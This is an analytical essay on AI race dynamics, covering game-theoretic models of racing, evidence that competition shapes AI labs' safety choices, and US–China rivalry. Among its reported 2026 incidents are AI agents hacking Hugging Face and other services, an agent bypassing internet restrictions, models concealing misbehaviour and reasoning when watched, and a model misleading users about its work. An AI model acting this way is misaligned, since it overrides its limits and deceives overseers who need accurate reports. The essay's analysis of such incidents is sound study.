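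One of his examples is Britain's navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to protect its shipping lanes, but any fleet strong enough for that could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built its own navy, Britain assumed it could only be meant for attack. By contrast, people can usually make their homes safer without alarming anyone, because a locked door does not threaten the neighbours.

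Even states that are content with the status quo can fail to cooperate. A government cannot bind its successors, so a rival that is peaceful now may not stay so. Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A country that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a single betrayal would destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign. The main disagreement in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb was whether the United States could survive a Soviet lead. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

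People can also talk themselves into a race by leaving out an option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building, but it left out the possibility that neither would build. Someone who argues for faster AI development only by asking what happens if a rival gets there first leaves out the same possibility.

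According to Jervis, the security dilemma is weaker when defence is easier than attack, and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI, defensive and offensive preparations are hard to tell apart. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and a foreign observer who sees only the data centre cannot tell which the model is for. Whether defence is easier than attack may vary from one use of AI to another.

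The dilemma also changes which remedies could work. Evidence that a rival has stopped may be enough to persuade a state racing out of fear to stop too, but such reassurance achieves little with a state that wants to dominate.

### When rivals can watch and respond

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The danger comes from developing the technology, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

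A firm deciding whether to continue compares the percentage gain in its future profits with the chance of disaster. If another month's work would raise all its future profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster, it continues. Once the chance of disaster exceeds the percentage gain, it prefers to stop if its rival also stops. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, the race ends no later than that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. This outcome is better than pessimists usually expect, but the stopping point still depends on the firms' profits and not on the harm to everyone else.

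Delay and distrust make the result much worse. If each firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may go on forever, and disaster is then certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it too likely that its rival would never stop. Faster detection does not always help, since a firm then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at middling levels of trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring can remove the outcome in which both stop early, while a larger improvement brings it back.

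Their second model covers pacing, which means limiting how fast the most capable models improve without stopping work on them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let each firm choose any speed between zero and a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster becomes possible only when the best model is ahead of what safety research can handle. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

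- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, and racing is stable.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle range. If they start level, pacing together forever would be worth about 16% more to each firm than racing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival is committed to racing, it ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too, and that loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

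If safety research moved at 0.9 of the maximum speed, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing would be stable at much lower levels of danger. This is partly because firms would give up less growth by matching the speed of safety research. A company that doubts its rivals can therefore help on its own by speeding up safety research, provided that the methods it develops also make its rivals' models safer.

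The longer a company can hide its progress, the more tempting it is to race instead of pacing itself. Suppose a company can keep a new model secret for six months and safety research moves at half speed. By racing secretly during those months, the company gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside inspector with lasting, employee-like access to a company, could shorten this period of secrecy.

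This need not contradict Armstrong's warning about information, because the two models concern different situations. Armstrong's teams cannot respond to what they learn, so news that a rival is close can only frighten them, whereas firms that meet repeatedly can use the same news to reward restraint. An inspector who confirmed that a company was keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing how its models work, might provide most of the benefit with little of the danger. That would be harder to arrange if the pace itself were commercially sensitive, as Anthropic implied when it redacted METR's evidence.

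### More companies and larger budgets

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. When there are enough companies, each one races even though it expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explained in UChicago Harris' *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

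This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. They may sincerely believe the danger is real and support rules that would bind everyone. The model cannot show that any particular executive thinks this way, because someone who exaggerated the danger to attract investors would behave similarly.

The effect of larger budgets also depends on the number of competitors. They always bring AGI sooner, but according to UChicago Harris, they may also make it safer when there are few companies, because each can afford to spend more on both safety and speed. Restricting compute could therefore reduce safety in a market with two or three developers. Merging companies would reduce the pressure in both this model and Armstrong's, but neither includes the political danger of leaving such a technology with one owner.

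Rivalry is only part of the problem. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for future benefits, the harm that falls on others, and competition with rivals. A monopolist would have no rivals, but it could still be impatient and ignore much of the harm to others.

### What the models take for granted

Nearly all of these results hold only if safety slows a developer down. This is plausible for long tests, restrictions on staff and decisions not to release a model. It is less plausible for work that makes a model follow instructions, because that work also makes the model more useful. A reader in an online discussion of Armstrong's paper, *AI arms race*, argued similarly that teams would need to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world. This gives developers a reason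 to prevent failures that appear in everyday use, but little reason to take precautions against a rare catastrophe, since those precautions may have no visible effect until they are needed.

Making a technology safer can increase the total risk. Suppose a developer would hold back a system with a 25% chance of causing disaster but release one with a 15% chance. Research that lowers the danger from 25% to 15% then raises the actual risk from zero to 15%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that can either deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it. They also find that the most reckless competitor may be a capable one that is slightly behind and very hostile to the leader. Letting that competitor catch up can then reduce the danger, so a larger lead does not always make a race safer.

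Armstrong's model also assumes that the winner takes everything, but today several companies sell competing AI models at the same time. Firms may still race without a single prize, as in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, where they earn continuing profits. But losing becomes less frightening, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. A windfall clause, a company's promise to share extraordinary profits, is meant to work this way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such a promise with Armstrong's formulas. In the earlier example, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 removed the risk completely. But a rival would have to believe that the winner would keep its promise even when nobody could force it to.

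The models differ on whom a disaster hurts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it is equally bad for every team, while *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes it hurts only the team that ignored safety. A shared disaster gives every company a reason to want a joint halt, but it makes caution less rewarding for a company acting alone, because its rivals can still ruin it. A company can protect itself by being careful when the damage falls only on whoever caused it. Many lesser accidents are closer to this second case, since the company responsible faces the lawsuits and loses the customers.

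An experiment suggests that personal risk alone does not stop people from racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

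The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had just made one. Players who fell behind also took more risks, but this result, which gave the paper its title, was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A new experiment would have to confirm both patterns. The participants were also playing for themselves in a short game, without the boards, regulators and colleagues who might restrain a company.

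In the models, customers also have little reason to pay for safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the market's income in each round according to how fast the teams develop, so the careless team earns more even before the race ends. If banks and hospitals paid more for a system that made fewer serious mistakes, the extra income could partly make up for a careful developer's slower pace, and Adam Thierer's expectation that companies will compete on safety would be more plausible. But buyers would have to recognise the safer product, and they would mainly pay to avoid harm to themselves. A hospital, for example, has much more reason to pay for a model that does not invent drug doses than for security that stops a foreign government from stealing the model's weights.

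## Evidence that competition changes what AI companies do

In models of an AI race, a developer takes less care because a rival is close. This is hard to show in real companies, because a company without rivals might also hurry to please its customers or investors. Competition would be a more likely cause if a company weakened a safety practice soon after a rival's move, or if it held back for a while and resumed when a rival got ahead. Either pattern would be more convincing if the same company had taken more care when no rival was close. Companies seldom publish when and why they made internal decisions, so most of the evidence is less direct.

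### Testing times

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators had six months to test GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called the change "reckless". Asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's recently updated safety framework, which includes the clause about less careful rivals.

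City AM presents the cut in testing time as part of a race with Google, Meta and xAI. This is plausible, since OpenAI had fewer serious competitors when it tested GPT-4. But by 2025 OpenAI was also releasing models more often, so each may have been a smaller step, and automation can make the same checks faster. The report is therefore good evidence that testing became shorter, but weaker evidence about why.

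OpenAI spent longer on the hacking risk of its Astra model in 2026 than it reportedly spent testing whole models in 2025, though the comparison is rough. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra might reach the "critical" threshold for hacking, at which a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers 27 days later, on 3 September, after slowing the release to add safety tests, as Axios reports in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The total testing time was longer than 27 days, because some testing must have taken place before 7 August.

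### Release counts, spending and grades

Release counts are easier to obtain but are weaker evidence of how careful companies are. NDTV cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, in which ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026. It puts the total for the large American developers that month at 10 to 12 or more. The American figure includes updates, variants and specialised versions, so the two counts may not be comparable. Release counts also include models that add little danger, such as cheaper versions of existing ones.

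The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also called for slower development in September. These calls did not immediately stop releases, but the release counts are a poor test of the leaders' sincerity because companies had probably trained most of those models beforehand.

Martin, a former US Treasury official, cites a projection in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027. The figure shows how much is at stake, but it is not evidence of a race on its own, because a company with no rivals might also build many data centres to serve paying customers. Martin also notes that in September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown. Investors may punish a slower company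 because they expect its rivals to take its customers, which is an effect of competition. They may also expect lower growth, which would matter to a monopolist too.

The two companies handled this pressure differently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay the company's share sale. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It announced the delay to its next model 11 days later, too late to affect the price at which it had sold the shares.

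The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has outside experts grade companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The grades can show which companies take more care at a given time. But the leading developers face much the same rivals, so differences between their grades probably have more to do with leadership, money or staff than with competition. A general fall in grades after a burst of releases would be better evidence of competition's effect, provided the experts had not changed their criteria. Releasing a model before its safety documents is a sign of haste, but only the timing of rivals' releases could connect that haste to competition.

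### The reasons companies give

The most direct evidence comes from companies that name their rivals as a reason for their decisions. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional safety promise in February 2026, Firstpost quoted its co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan also mentioned the rapid advance of AI, and Anthropic had said that a single company might be unable to meet the policy's higher levels at all. Competition was therefore one of several stated reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed.

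Companies may also find it convenient to blame competitors. If rivals were all that kept them from being more careful, they should welcome safety rules that apply to everyone. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states, including Massachusetts, that would require outside audits. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, and it may have objected to particular terms in the bills. A state law might also fail to reach some foreign rivals. But an audit requirement would apply to OpenAI's main American competitors too, so opposing it suggests that the company cares about cost or control as well as competition.

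Competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls a commercial "race to the bottom" very real but also describes an opposing force (Amodei, 2026). When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei gives no figures or examples, and he has an interest in the story, but the mechanism is reasonable because skilled researchers are scarce.

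He also admits that a leading company speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade because even the best current safety practices are inadequate. If both men are right about these effects, competition could improve visible practices, such as published safety research, while leaving less time to do the work well.

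### What the Hugging Face incident reveals about care

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They gained full control of one Hugging Face server and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The incident did not affect OpenAI customers' data. Fortune (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

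METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents in separate test environments were involved from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at that week (Fortune, 2026). Three of them worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to METR's text, reposted by beSpacific (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they identified. The public has an independent account of how the agents behaved, but the investigators had little time and mostly studied a period that OpenAI chose.

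OpenAI's account does show a lack of care. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. At that time, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. A company in less of a hurry might have investigated the first warning more thoroughly. But large organisations without close competitors also fail to pass warnings between teams, and OpenAI explains the agents' behaviour mainly by how it trained them and how difficult their tasks were.

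Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. Pressure to move fast could explain why four competitors had similar accidents, but so could a shared technical problem, since all of them were testing models that had become much better at hacking. Meta blamed a misconfigured test at Irregular, an outside security firm, and a misconfigured outside test also caused one of Anthropic's incidents. Companies can make such mistakes with or without competitive pressure.

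The order of the disclosures suggests that one company's disclosure can sometimes lead its rivals to be more open. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported three intrusions on 30 July, and Meta followed on 5 August. Google did not disclose its three intrusions, which happened in May, until 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. The inquiry seems to have influenced Google more than the other companies' disclosures did.

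### OpenAI's first pause and the release of Astra

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training and tests continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown perhaps the first public case of a frontier developer slowing work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

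OpenAI has not said how much the pause cost, but it wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that ongoing monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute that the monitored models use. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use this compute for research or customers, which is the kind of trade-off assumed in models of an AI race.

By September OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative and reported its statement that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month. This sequence could mean that OpenAI ended its restraint because rivals had advanced.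 It could also mean that OpenAI finished its safety work and then released the models that the pause had delayed. OpenAI also released Astra in stages and limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, which it would have had less reason to do if it were concerned only with catching up.

The testers' evidence from before the release could help separate these explanations. Rodriguez reported that testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, but she does not name them. She adds that the model wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, is consistent with part of her account. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious warnings as that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI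 acknowledged that the model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

When the outside tester METR (2026) reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it wrote that it could become more worried if a later model behaved much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect the ambiguity in Astra's improved results, which could reflect either better behaviour or better concealment.

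A tester who cannot establish that a model is safe may not have advised against releasing it. More weeks of the same tests would probably not have resolved the doubt, because the model could still have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI also based its case for release on precautions, including stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's actions and reasoning, and an alignment check before staff could use it. OpenAI accepted considerable uncertainty when it released the model, but that does not show that it would have waited for better evidence if Anthropic had been further behind.

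### A second pause and a cancelled model

OpenAI paused work again in late September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also decided not to resume training that model.

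*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the company's second training pause in three months and that OpenAI expected to need more. OpenAI paused just after catching up with its rivals' releases, when a company driven only by competition would be least willing to stop. President Trump publicly opposed slowing American developers, so OpenAI was not simply following the government's wishes.

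Days later, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that it also kept working without checking with them and used outside services when this could be risky. The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and complex work without supervision, so OpenAI gave up an improvement that customers could have noticed.

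The cancellation was a limited sacrifice. OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model, so it may recover much of what it spent on training. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the company had released GPT-6 Astra only that month, followed by Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation, so customers already had new models. Many businesses would also reject an assistant that lies about its work. Safety and commercial interest therefore partly aligned, which makes the cancellation weaker evidence that OpenAI will accept a loss when they conflict. OpenAI also faced a lawsuit from Florida and a Senate hearing on rogue agents that week.

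### Anthropic's two slowdowns

Anthropic also held back during the summer, although it had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as abilities advanced, as long as its safeguards were followed. After finding its own incidents, it stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security standards before resuming feature work. Most of the training had resumed by 1 September.

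Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited both companies' pauses to a letter from AI employees about competitive pressure and slower development, which the companies had endorsed within hours. The accidents explain the pauses at least as well, since OpenAI began restricting its models immediately after learning of the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's measures addressed the same kind of failure.

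Anthropic's second slowdown, the six-week delay to its next model, is better evidence of voluntary restraint because no accident prompted it. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one during testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Smaller research projects continued. Mathur reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft.

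How much a company loses by pausing depends on how close its competitors are. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival were three months, a six-week pause would use up half of it. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a rival that kept going would increase the length of tasks its models can complete by about 30% in six weeks, or 9% in the two weeks that OpenAI paused. These are upper estimates of the loss, since both companies continued other research.

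### Whether rivals used the gap

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article that mocks Anthropic's call for restraint. Google says the last one ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. The releases came after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and overlapped with the start of Anthropic's delay.

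Google was probably not responding to either decision. Training and testing a frontier model takes longer than the few weeks between OpenAI's cancellation and the first Gemini 4 release, and Anthropic announced its delay 12 days after the last Gemini 4 release. Anthropic was not visibly behind at the time, since it had announced two models on 9 November. A delay at the start of training affects products months later, so any advantage to Google or OpenAI would appear in 2027. Anthropic could lose customers sooner over the models it kept back from general release.

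Rivals may also have gained less than the number of weeks suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their training during the same summer, which limited how far either could pull ahead of the other. A company that pauses loses less ground when an accident affects several companies at once. The effect resembles a short agreement to slow down, although nobody made one.

### Separating competition from other causes

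The companies' written policies are the best support for the claim that competition changes what they do. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their safety requirements more dependent on rivals' conduct, and Kaplan publicly gave competition as a reason. The effect on daily work is less certain. Testing became shorter as competition grew, but so much else changed that the timing alone cannot establish the cause. The events of 2026 also show that accidents can slow a company even when its competitors are close, at least for a few weeks.

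Public evidence may miss much of competition's influence. Managers who reject a three-month delay because a rival is about to release a model have no reason to announce that decision, whereas a company that pauses can expect some credit for saying so. The known pauses are therefore an unrepresentative sample of decisions about speed. Internal records could correct this if they showed what safety staff asked for, what managers allowed and which competitors they discussed.

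Anthropic's decision in January 2027 on whether to begin training or extend its delay will be a clearer test of competition's influence than most past decisions. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is not satisfactory. If Anthropic began training with that work unfinished just after a rival released a stronger model, there would be a much better case that competition was the cause. Extending the delay under the same conditions would be evidence against competition's influence. Anthropic has started to work with embedded evaluators, who could see whether the work was finished, but the public will find out only if the evaluators are free to report it.

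## Whether the United States and China are in an arms race

The phrase "AI arms race" covers three contests between the United States and China. Companies compete for customers, governments to lead in the technology, and armed forces to build better weapons. Only the last would be an arms race in the usual sense. People often use evidence about one contest to make claims about another. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of Andrew Yang, a candidate who said in a 2019 presidential debate that the United States was potentially losing "the AI arms race to China". To support his view, it cites China's data and investment in research rather than its weapons.

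Two rivals can also speed up for separate reasons, such as pleasing investors or making up for a shrinking workforce. They are racing each other only if each is responding to what the other does, so the order of events and the reasons people give are better evidence of a race than the size of the budgets.

### Companies competing for customers

American and Chinese AI companies respond to each other. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) uses this sequence to argue that a leader in AI cannot stay far ahead for long. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release of o1 proved that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort.

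Companies can copy a rival's model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Three US security agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called it groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

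The competition between American and Chinese AI companies is ordinary commercial rivalry. CEPA, an American think tank, points out that profit drives these companies and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success. Chinese companies also face much of their competition at home. In The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence describes a Chinese market with more than 1,100 large language models and a price war so harsh that the industry may not make a profit until 2030. A Chinese company that cuts its prices may therefore be responding to another Chinese company rather than to OpenAI.

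The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the same low prices to state strategy. Its report finds that China deliberately promotes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make other countries dependent on them. The foreword compares the models with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Lea's explanation and the committee's are compatible, since a state can support companies that are also undercutting one another. But a subsidised export drive is more a contest for markets than an arms race. An annex covers the developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. Military ties would be closer to an arms race, though one company's ties would not make the whole industry part of one.

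### Governments competing for the lead

The US government describes its AI policy as a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race" and opens by declaring that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance". When the heads of leading American companies called for slower development in September 2026, Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. He also called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that nothing else would matter if Beijing took the lead, according to *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

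Chinese officials are less consistent. In June a foreign ministry spokesperson said that AI should not slide into "an arena of confrontation" (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). In July Xi Jinping called for a "symphony of global cooperation" (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026). But in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had become the main field of technological competition and a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers (quoted at length in The Insider, *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, in Russian).

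The two governments respond to each other most clearly over chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Chen described China's development of its own processors as a response. When Washington added curbs in November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times. China's 2017 plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies that plan as the source of American fears of losing.

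Spending is much less evenly matched. Stanford University's AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). Chinese government funds complicate the comparison, because they put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $8 billion a year. The funds probably invested more in later years, but closing the gap would take more than thirty times that average. Most of the American money comes from investors who hope for a return, so it is weak evidence of how the US government responds to China's.

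### Armed forces competing in weapons

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, tested the military contest against a definition that Michael Wallace published in 1979. Under that definition, two or more states are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than domestic pressures. The states must also be roughly comparable in capability and have closely linked foreign and defence policies. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%.

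Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capability and linked policies, but found that spending was far too low for an arms race. One estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", in which the armed forces that are best at putting the technology to use gain the advantage.

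Wallace's definition measures whole defence budgets, so it could miss a build-up confined to AI for years. If AI accounts for 1% of a budget and spending on it doubles in a year, that adds only one percentage point to the budget's growth. The Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. These figures must use a narrower definition than the $5 billion estimate, but they imply growth of about 31% a year, well above Wallace's threshold. However, small programmes often grow that fast without a rival, and there is no comparable public series for China.

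American leaders talk as if the military contest were a race. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the military to build AI into various systems on the grounds that "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a direct statement that competition justifies taking less care. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which may help the United States field more autonomous weapons. But the command would be part of an arms race only if American planners were responding to a Chinese build-up or if China responded with its own.

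Chinese officials use more cautious language. In March 2026 the defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin called for human control over all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). A reporter had asked him about an American demand that technology companies allow the military unrestricted use of their AI, so his answer was also a criticism of a rival. Fudan University (2026) reports that in June China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend and that China gave priority to preventing risks. A government that considers a trend irreversible has a reason to follow it. China also declined to sign February's declaration on human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Its official statements are therefore weak evidence of restraint and give little information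 about what its military is buying.

Scharre thinks the term "security dilemma" describes the military contest better than "arms race" does. He worries most about speed. If one side lets machines make decisions faster than people can, the other may feel forced to do the same, leaving both with less control over a war. He compares this with financial markets, where computers trading in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. No authority can halt two armies the way regulators can halt trading. Such a contest would not require large budgets, so the absence of an arms race in Wallace's sense is only partly reassuring.

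### How far apart the models are

Much of the alarm in Washington concerns the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Published estimates range from almost nothing to nine months, and much of the difference comes from how the gap is measured.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score and uses it to measure how long Chinese models take to match earlier American models. Between 2023 and the end of 2025 the lag averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145.1, while OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 146.8. The margins of error overlap, so the two models may have been equally capable.

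A lag in months also depends on how it is measured, because scores jump when companies release new models. Suppose a Chinese model appears in December with a score between those of American models from March and July. The lag is nine months if measured from the weaker American model and five if measured from the stronger one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's results and compare the lines.

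Percentages can make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it is. Stanford's AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, or 1,503 to 1,464, on Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. That percentage means little because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This preference is slight, but it also depends on style and does not measure how hard a problem each model can solve.

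In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap between American and Chinese models on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks, had narrowed to 3% from about 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 out of 100 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more marks. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

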